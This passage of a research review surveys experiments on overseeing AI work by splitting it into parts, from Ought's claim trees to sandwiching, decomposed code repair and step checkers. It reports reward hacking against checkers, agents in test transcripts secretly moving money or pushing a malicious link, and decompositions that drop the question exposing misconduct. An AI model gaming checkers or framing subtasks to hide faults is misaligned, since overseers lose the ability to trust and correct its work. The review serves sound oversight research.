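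Ought gave several reasons not to conclude much from the result. Some players could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so a failure might not have been caused by splitting the work. Most players took few turns, although it usually took several to learn to help the next player make progress instead of pushing ahead. Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than ordinary work when the players are inexperienced. The experiment measured whether people could solve problems, and apart from the 41-player chain, it provides little evidence about whether they noticed errors.

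### From solving to judging

In late 2018 Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which small groups broke questions into pieces, mostly reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The time limit made participants frantic, so Ought decided it would be better to limit how much text they could read and write.

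In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, which is often easier, just as checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between two answers in the same way.

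These games grew too large to finish. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to be reliable. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so several people had to judge each step. Ought had hoped that good ways of splitting a question would emerge from play, but finding them took concentrated work by people who knew some probability and logic. The people who designed the questions therefore needed considerable expertise, even if the judges might not.

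### Arguments about film reviews

Ought then tried much smaller arguments, which experts wrote out in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with a "claim tree" of subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

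Each judge saw only one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined the verdicts on the steps by the weakest-link rule.

The analysis covers 49 claim trees and 2,722 judgments. Of the main claims, 24 were true and 25 false. Ought also showed people the main claims without any evidence, to check that nobody could guess the answers from the wording. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51.

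People did better with evidence, but how much better depended on how Ought combined their judgments. For each step, Ought ranked the judges' probabilities from lowest to highest, took the value at a chosen point in the ranking, and passed the step if that value exceeded a threshold. The table compares three versions of the test, using the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The last row uses a plain setting, with the value taken a quarter of the way up the ranking and a threshold of 50%.

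| What judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only, best settings | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| Claim and quotations, best settings | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims, best settings | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims, plain setting | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 16 or 17 of 25 | 12 of 24 |

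The method in the third row rejected 96% of the false claims, but it also rejected 58% of the true ones. Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, which can make results look better than they are. In the first row, judges who had no evidence reached a precision of 1.00 because the chosen settings accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true.

At the plain setting, 29 of the 49 verdicts were right, or 28 according to Ought's own list of mistakes. Tossing a coin for each claim would get at least 29 right about one time in eight. The judgments still contained some information. Nine trees with false claims, but only one with a true claim, had at least one step where the value a quarter of the way up the ranking was below 25%. Rejecting only those ten trees would give a detection rate of 36% and a false alarm rate of about 4%, although that threshold was also chosen after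 looking at the results.

False alarms would be much more common in longer arguments. The trees had about four steps on average, so if judges reject sound steps independently, a false alarm rate of 58% for a whole tree means they reject about 19% of sound steps. A correct argument with 20 steps would then pass less than 2% of the time. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, and most average estimates were above 50% even for claims that the experts considered false. Ought therefore had to give the most sceptical judges a lot of weight to catch false claims, which also made it reject many true ones.

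#### A gap that no quotation could show

One false claim got through even though each of its steps looked sound. In simplified form, it stated that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
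3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. None of the subclaims specifies which aspect of the film excited the reviewer, and a judge has to notice that gap to reject the argument. A very careful judge could notice it, but couldn't learn from the step what the reviewer admired. The second expert knew, but could reply only with quotations, and no quotation from the review stated that the argument was missing something.

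Other quotations misled only because they were taken out of context. For example, an expert claimed that a film was about high school activists, and quoted passages that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the characters was a college graduate. The clues were scattered through a review that might be 5,000 characters long, but each rebuttal could contain only 200 characters.

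Ought examined all the mistakes at the plain setting. Of the nine false claims accepted, eight got through partly because judges overlooked missing evidence, and eight partly because a single step was too complex. Seven had both problems. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as quotations, and making each step simpler. But simpler steps would mean larger trees, and so more chances for a false alarm.

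Its 12 rejections of true claims had different causes. In eight, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially, such as a vague claim or an overly specific subclaim. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. One review conveyed approval through a paragraph about the heroine's many small humiliations, none of which expressed much approval on its own. Having other people review the trees can fix the experts' mistakes, but evidence that builds up gradually is harder to divide.

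Ought listed many other limitations. The same experts, all Ought employees, chose the claims and built the trees, and they were told to choose claims that suited trees of this size. Some judges saw several steps from the same tree, and those who judged main claims could read more text than those who judged from quotations alone. The results did not establish that adding subclaims helped. Ought also did not have judges read the full reviews, so nobody knows how much the isolation reduced accuracy.

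### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI applied the idea to a longer task and trained a real model on the results. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their method is a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program does the splitting:

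1. The program cuts a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each one.
2. It joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
3. It repeats the process until a single summary covers the whole book.

OpenAI trained the model on example summaries written by paid labellers and on the labellers' choices between pairs of the model's own summaries. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which was a passage of the book at the first stage and a set of earlier summaries at every later stage. If one of those earlier summaries contained a mistake, a later summary that repeated it counted as accurate. Labellers could also see earlier summaries from the same level for context, so they were less isolated than the participants in Ought's tests.

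A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. The method saved labour because labellers judged only a sample of the pieces. They needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 to compare two summaries of it. At that pace, judging all 200 passages of one book would take about 13 hours, slightly longer than reading it. Several people could share the work, but checking every piece of a particular summary would save no labour overall.

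To test the finished models, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, and people's summaries sometimes got the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's.

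Labellers also rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. An overseer who judged the whole by the ratings of its pieces would therefore have overestimated its quality. Labellers agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so mistakes in one part of the system made the checks on later parts less reliable.

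#### Faults that the local checks missed

A model summarising a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* mistook an invitation to dance for a proposal of marriage. In the passage, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear. A labeller who saw only the passage could reasonably have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues note that mystery novels pose a similar problem, because an early detail may matter only much later. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

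The most common and serious fault was confusion about characters. In one summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a character named Mo dies in a crash and later attends a wedding. The summary also describes two characters as brothers, though a labeller's summary places them in different families. A reader can notice the contradiction about Mo from the finished summary alone, but finding out who really died means going back through the earlier summaries to the original text. Wu and colleagues point out that, for isolated facts, the tree structure makes this easier than it would be without intermediate summaries.

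When a summary omits something, there is no statement for a reader to trace. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Readers would notice that omission because they already know who Obama is, but they could not notice a similar one in a summary of an unfamiliar novel.

All six non-fiction books in the set of 40 ranked among the 11 best-rated. Their chapters may make more sense on their own than a novel's do, which would suit this way of splitting, but six books are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text when the summaries they were judging from seemed contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because it would have complicated their software and the labellers' task, and because their models could take in only a limited amount of text.

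The labellers were fluent readers of English who could have judged any of these summaries given time to read the books. The study shows that people can usefully train a model by judging pieces, but it measured the quality of the summaries after training, not the share of errors labellers caught.

### What came afterwards

Ought stopped running experiments of this kind. Its later posts are about forecasting and then Elicit, an AI research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers. Looking back in August 2022, Ought described its early findings as "brittle" and highly dependent on the choice of task. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or the task was unsuitable.

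No one appears to have repeated the film-review test with new people, different texts, and settings fixed in advance. Researchers instead began giving the isolated roles to language models. EleutherAI, an AI research group, had GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems step by step. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two, and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4%, and 2% when it had to answer directly. Splitting the problems helped at every level, but accuracy still fell as nesting increased because a mistake at any step spoils the result.

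## Experiments in which non-experts checked AI work split into parts

Ought's participants lacked time and context rather than skill. A more direct test needs people who lack a relevant skill, a model that makes mistakes they might miss, and a reliable way to find out afterwards who was right.

### Sandwiching

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe an experimental design called sandwiching, which follows a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well they did. For example, people with no medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians would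 then grade the advice.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if AI systems surpassed the best human experts, except that experts can still find the non-experts' mistakes. Researchers can simplify the design by replacing the experts with questions that have known answers, as Bowman and colleagues did in their own trial. Participants chatted with a model to answer difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes for each. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it.

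That trial did not split problems into parts. It was also small, with 100 questions and four people for each task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person who did far better unaided than the rest. But it suggests that studies of decomposition should test whether splitting a problem works better than letting people talk to the model about the whole problem, since people may already be able to supervise a model fairly well that way.

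### Repairing faulty programs

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. Thirty Python programmers worked for a total of 177 hours on programs that GPT-4 had written for programming-contest problems. The 11 experts could solve problems that the practice website LeetCode rates as hard, and six of them had won medals in national or international contests. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but hardly any hard ones.

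Each participant received a problem, a few example tests and a faulty program to debug. Some programs were in their original form. A model had divided the others into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. Wen and colleagues compared the outputs of the two forms on test cases to check that dividing a program had not changed what it did. A repair counted as complete if the program passed every test.

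| Programs fully repaired, out of 30 | Original form | Divided by the trained method |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 (30.0%) | 19 (63.3%) |
| Experts | 17 (56.7%) | 27 (90.0%) |

Decomposition also saved time. Non-experts needed 40 minutes to get the original programs to pass 68% of tests on average, and 12 minutes to do the same with the divided ones. Most of the benefit was on hard problems, and easy ones gained very little.

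Wen and colleagues emphasise that non-experts with divided programs did about as well as experts with undivided ones. But each group repaired ten more of the 30 programs when they were divided, leaving three unrepaired by experts and 11 by non-experts, so the gap between the groups stayed at eight. Thirty programs are too few to show that the gap was exactly unchanged, but there is no sign that decomposition made up for a lack of skill.

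The study measured repair rather than detection. Repairing a program is harder than noticing that it is wrong, so some participants may have found faults they could not fix. However, participants did not have to decide whether anything was wrong, as an overseer normally does, because Wen and colleagues had removed every program that already passed all its tests and asked participants to debug the rest. Without correct programs, the study also cannot provide a false alarm rate.

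#### Choosing where to divide

The way a program was divided made a difference. Wen and colleagues compared their method with a simple rule that puts every loop and every "if" statement into its own function, and with a model that received only a few examples written by the researchers. Their own method learned from people's experience of repairing programs. It scored each division by adding up the share of tests that the program passed at each moment of the repair:

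η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

If a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of a one-hour session and someone repairs it completely after 20 minutes, the score is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If the repair takes 40 minutes, the score is 36. Participants also explained what had helped or hindered them. Using five pairs of better and worse divisions as examples, one model criticised a proposed division, a second revised it and a third chose among the candidates. People repaired more programs, and repaired them faster, with these divisions than with those from either alternative.

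Some of the useful divisions exposed errors that are hard to see in a single part. One program had separate functions for two special cases, and seeing them side by side led people to notice that a third was missing. Another had a function for switching a single door, which made it clear that the program treated the doors as independent when they were linked in the problem. Participants could notice these errors because they saw the whole program and the problem, whereas an overseer who saw only one function would not have known how many special cases there should be.

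People shown two divisions of the same program picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4, given the five example pairs, picked it 78.1% of the time. Less skilled overseers therefore cannot be expected to choose a good division by looking at it, and a designer's intuition may be no better. Choosing one requires measuring how well people work with each version.

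Wen and colleagues divided programs that GPT-4 had already written. When they asked GPT-4 to write its programs in divided form from the start, the share that passed every test fell from 18.3% to 16.7%. They note that their non-experts were better programmers than beginners, and that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

### Data analysis in steps or phases

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared two ways of splitting a task with a conversation about the undivided task. Their 18 participants each used three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo. One was an ordinary chat assistant that solved the whole task at once. The "stepwise" tool worked through one subgoal at a time, showing its assumptions and then the code for each. The "phasewise" tool covered the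 whole task in three phases: its assumptions about the data, a plan and the code. Users of the stepwise and phasewise tools could edit the assumptions before the code ran.

Every task contained two traps that caused the AI to make mistakes when it worked alone. One task was to list Nivea's five best-rated products from a table that split them across several sub-brands and had ratings that needed cleaning up. Participants knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes, but in 31 of 108 attempts they said they had finished while an error remained.

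| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Finished too early, with errors remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Never completed correctly | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average minutes for completed tasks | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The first row of errors favours the divided tools, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.606). The differences in time were not significant either. Participants still rated verification as significantly easier with both divided tools, and felt more in control. After inspecting every step, one participant felt less need to validate the result at the end. That is risky if the error lies in how the steps fit together.

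These participants were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data, so they were not less skilled overseers, and several said they had to read the code to verify it. The tools that split the work into parts also had extra features, such as a button for asking questions about a line of code, which may account for some of their better ratings. A larger study might find a real reduction in missed errors. The ratings are evidence that people prefer to check work in pieces, but they don't measure how many errors people catch.

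Two later studies of AI agents also found that people's confidence did not track their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reading a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but the share of defects they caught varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the specific evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

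### Subtasks for lay people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people with no special expertise on a much wider range of work. Together, the participants answered 1,886 questions from nine existing collections without the researchers' AI assistance. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, a majority vote of participants was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

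For the 191 questions on which the model was least sure of itself, they tried a procedure called subtask delegation:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, answers each one and states how confident it is.
2. A person answers the subtasks on which its confidence is below 80%, and may override the others.
3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final answer.

Xu and colleagues used 69 of these questions to tune their methods and 122 to measure the results. Some of the large changes they reported are based on very few questions, including a gain of 25 points on long reading passages and a loss of 41.7 points on graduate-level science.

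| Type of question | Number | People alone right | With subtasks right | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception detection | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

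Delegation did worse overall than either people or the model working alone. It did best on fact search, where nearly half of the subtasks went to people. These questions link several facts, such as who won an election in the year a certain person was born, and a lay person can look up each fact separately. The two correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles, were also to questions where people had something specific to look up.

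The gain on long reading passages has little to do with human checking. GPT-5-mini had such high confidence in its answers that it sent only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, and the result only matched the model's own score. On some of the science questions, it sent none because it had high confidence in every intermediate answer, but the final answer was still wrong. The correct option on the science questions was always listed first, which may have raised the scores of people working alone, though Xu and colleagues doubt that it mattered much.

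The 76 questions that the model got wrong matter most for oversight. Individual participants answered 19.3% of them correctly without help and 20.5% with subtasks, which is no real difference. Xu and colleagues also built a combined system that used delegated answers only when its confidence estimates favoured them. It answered 69.2% of the 952 questions correctly, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference far too small to confirm in this study.

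It is unclear whether participants saw the AI's answers. According to the description of the interface, the AI's proposed answer appeared beside each subtask. But according to the discussion of the results, participants worked without seeing the AI's answers, which is why they did not seem to rely on it too heavily. If the answers were on the screen, that explanation is wrong.

#### Fourteen questions about a payment

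The worst result was on deception detection, where participants judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. The paper's introduction reports a change of zero points on these questions, but the detailed results show that accuracy was zero.

In one transcript, an agent doing routine office work secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the case into 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification. It answered all of them with high confidence, so no person was asked to answer any. None of the subtasks covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, so the last step, which combined the answers, had no judgement on that question to include.

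All 14 answers could have been correct, because a payment can have the right format and appear in the right column while going to the wrong account. Better checking of the subtasks would not have helped, and neither would the weakest-link rule, since there may not have been a weak link. This was a boundary error that arose in the first step, when the model replaced a question about the agent's conduct with questions about the agent's work.

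The same thing happened with a tutor that tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks, on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. The subtasks for a third transcript were a little better because they included checking the false claim that an assistant was promoting, but none directly addressed whether the assistant was being deceptive. All 17 questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would normally get about half of them right. Getting them all wrong suggests that many final answers did not address the question at all.

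Participants could see the original question, so an attentive person could have noticed that the subtasks didn't address it. But participants were asked only to answer the subtasks, and GPT-5-mini gave the final verdict. This is a serious weakness if the system under supervision, or a similar model, also decides how to divide the work, because it can leave out the question that would expose a problem, even without intending to mislead.

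### Keeping the question in view

Several of the same researchers revised the procedure for a larger study. In Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the model first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask relates to it. People can edit the answers the model filled in, answer the subtasks it left blank and review the final response. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, and took the most common of three people's answers to each question.

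People's accuracy at detecting deception no longer fell sharply. On transcripts of agents that might be pursuing a hidden harmful task, it rose from about 61% without help to 71.7% with subtasks. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that produced the subtasks, also scored 71.7% when it worked alone. Across all questions, people's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

The small overall gain hides a large loss where oversight matters most. Out of every 1,000 questions, the published percentages imply roughly these numbers of correct human answers:

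| | Gemini right (634) | Gemini wrong (366) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with subtasks | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With subtasks, people agreed more often with both the model's correct answers and its mistakes. Of the questions Gemini got wrong, people answered 36.2% correctly when working alone but only 21.8% with its help. A person who repeats a model's correct answer adds nothing to oversight, so the 72 extra agreements with correct answers do not make up for the 52 lost corrections.

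In one set of questions, people had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it. Using subtasks made them more lenient. The share of detailed unsafe plans they correctly rejected fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, while they accepted more of the safe ones.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. For the transcripts of agents with hidden tasks, the answer key appears to record whether the harmful task succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed could wrongly count as innocent. But people also corrected fewer of the model's errors with a second kind of help, in which a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered three possible answers. The share they answered correctly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

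The wording of the subtasks may partly explain why. In one case, people had to choose the better of two replies to someone who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three people working alone chose the reply that engaged with the person's specific point, which matched the answer key. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply validated the concern with more empathy and detail, and then which was better overall, with the other reply already filled in as the answer to both. The subtasks looked like a careful analysis, but each one restated Gemini's preference. All three people who saw them chose the reply Gemini preferred, even though most took longer than the people working alone.

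On questions about cultural knowledge, for example, the model pre-filled answers for 96% of subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it pre-filled every answer. People then mainly had to approve or edit these answers, as in an ordinary review of finished work.

Splitting a task could also lose the model's correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini's own answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the interface showed only the subtasks. Three people started from different pre-filled facts, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of them had seen the correct name in the first round but rejected it because of arguments made in the second.

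People working without AI help are worth keeping as overseers because their mistakes differ from the models'. Shi and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.41 between the correctness of people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing any advice, and cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. In the research assistant, the reader would see the relevant table from a study and give the dose before seeing the figure that the extraction module had copied. The reader would still be checking one small part, but couldn't simply agree with the module because its answer would be hidden at first.

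## Experiments with weaker AI models as checkers

A person needs time to work out a figure before looking at the module's answer. A cheaper or older AI model could do this for every row of every extraction table, without tiring or approving answers out of habit. Researchers can also collect thousands of its judgements cheaply.

However, an AI checker may share blind spots with the model it checks. Developers can also train a system against an AI checker for thousands of rounds, which gives the system many more chances to learn what the checker misses than it would have with a human checker. Some experiments use a checker as capable as the model that did the work, so they can show that splitting the work helps, but not that it makes up for a checker's lack of skill.

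### Finding the first wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school maths problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many right answers as feedback on each step. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a learned checker that imitated that feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a checker on about 800,000 human labels for single steps. When choosing among many solutions to harder problems, it chose a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a checker trained on final answers.

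Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 AI checkers on much harder work. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. GPT-5 was the best checker, with an average accuracy of 87% across correct and wrong steps. The published averages for four other models imply these rates:

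| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

The weaker checkers raised few false alarms because they approved almost everything. The models' ranking as checkers roughly matched their ability to solve such problems. For hard mathematics, this counts against the claim that dividing work into steps makes it easy enough for weak checkers, since a single step of a proof can still be too difficult for them.

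Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checkers find the first wrong step better when asked for it directly or when asked for a verdict on every step. Their score is high only if a checker does well on both sound and faulty solutions. Judging every step raised GPT-5's score from 70 to 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52 to 63, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 21 to 12. Results for the smaller models were mixed, and the strongest models tended to gain the most.

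When the small model gpt-oss-20B, used as a checker, reasoned for longer, its score for judging steps rose from 60 to 71. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgements made no meaningful difference.

More hopefully, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were usually more accurate at checking their own steps than at writing them. But that is a low bar, because if 60% of a model's steps are correct, a checker that approves all of them is right 60% of the time. To do better, a checker only has to reject slightly more wrong steps than correct ones.

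### Splitting proofs for an equally capable checker

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared ways of checking 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 flawed. All the methods used versions of GPT-5.4, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
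| Judging one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Writing out the justification for each step | 8 | 10 |

The last method applies the weakest-link rule. An agent expands each step, lists what it takes from the proof and outside sources, and accepts the proof only if it can justify every step. It caught all the flawed proofs but could not verify three valid ones, because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. For example, one proof assumed a property that experts in its field take for granted but the general definition does not guarantee.

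With only 21 proofs, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when asked once to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen published discussions of the proofs, but a better question might still help as much as splitting.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined splitting with the proof assistant Lean in a larger test. Its system breaks a proof into small steps, records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one, and looks for the earliest suspicious step. It then turns the suspicious claims into statements that Lean can check. Using GPT-5.4 to read the proofs, the system located the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-level cases, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the rates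 were 84.5% and 75.0%.

The splitting keeps Lean focused on the argument that the proof actually makes. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful prover might find its own route from a to c and never expose a mistake about b. Lean might also prove a badly translated claim, so the system gives each translation a faithfulness score:

S = √(P × C) × H

P is how well the translation preserves the premises, C is how well it preserves the conclusion, and H is how well it preserves the overall meaning, all between 0 and 1. If the conclusion and overall meaning score 1 but the premises score 0.25, S is 0.5. An AI model makes these judgements, so the method still depends on that model being capable enough to notice a bad translation.

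### Training against a step checker

A checker that works well on existing solutions can fail once a model is trained to maximize its scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition problems, using only the scores from a step checker as its reward. With a checker called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. When the researchers reworded the model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, because the model had partly learned a style that the checker scored highly.

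With another checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training rounds and accuracy fell to zero. This checker gives a solution the score of its worst step, which is a version of the weakest-link rule. The model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so it received full marks. A search module could similarly pass a check for irrelevant studies by returning no studies at all.

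The Qwen checker's scores also depended little on the question being answered. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and left only the solution, the scores fell by an average of 0.07. This checker would often miss boundary errors in which the steps are correct but answer the wrong question. However, these were small open checkers, and the model in training could solve hardly any of the problems at the start, so raising the checker's score was much easier for it than learning the mathematics.

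Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could measure the damage exactly. They trained a model to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. With only 124,416 possible cases, a program could work out which features determined each decision and score the explanations.

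They then trained the model with flawed checkers and used the exact checker to measure its true score. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Extra features never make an explanation fail that test, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed checker's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact checker raised the true score to an average of 0.87.

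A checker that looked only at whether the decision was right soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model stopped learning. Random mistakes by the checker weakened the training signal. Using an AI judge did no harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited, and exact calculations did the rest of the checking.

Developers can look for such weaknesses in advance by testing a checker on pairs of explanations whose true quality they know. The checker that encouraged padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. Arunkumar and colleagues found that this checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs compared with exact training, though by varying amounts. This test requires examples of known quality, which are hardest to get for work that no overseer can judge.

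### Programs divided into functions

Wen and colleagues, who found that dividing programs into parts helped people repair faults, also asked GPT-4 to judge whether its own programs were correct. The problems came from two programming-contest collections, APPS and Code-Contests.

| Checker and problems | Accuracy on original programs | Accuracy on divided programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, APPS | 10.2% | 42.9% |
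| GPT-4, Code-Contests | 26.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 6.1% | 22.4% |

About 82% of the original APPS programs and 94% of the Code-Contests programs were faulty. A checker that approved every APPS program would be right about 18% of the time, so 10.2% is implausibly low for accuracy over all of them. The APPS figures in the table match whole numbers out of the 98 faulty programs (10 and 42 for GPT-4, 6 and 22 for GPT-3.5), so they are probably detection rates. If so, GPT-4 still missed more than half of the faulty APPS programs after division, and the figures don't measure how many correct programs it rejected.

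GPT-3.5 did better with divided programs than GPT-4 did with undivided ones. But dividing the programs helped GPT-4 more, and the gap between the two models grew from about 4 percentage points to 20. Dividing the work also helped the human programmers, and the more skilled ones still did better.

Weaker models also make worse checkers when they use formal tools. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which AI models try to prove that programs are correct or faulty. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system verified 57% of the correct programs, and 92% of its claims that a program was correct were right. With weaker models, the results were worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified far fewer programs, and GPT-5-mini made more false claims. The decline was smaller for showing that programs were faulty, which takes only one failing case, whereas proving a program correct means covering every case.

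### Grading with a checklist

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to grade AI agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to divide its replication into smaller and smaller requirements, ending with 8,316 in total across the 20 papers that a grader can mark as met or not met. The overall score is a weighted average of these marks.

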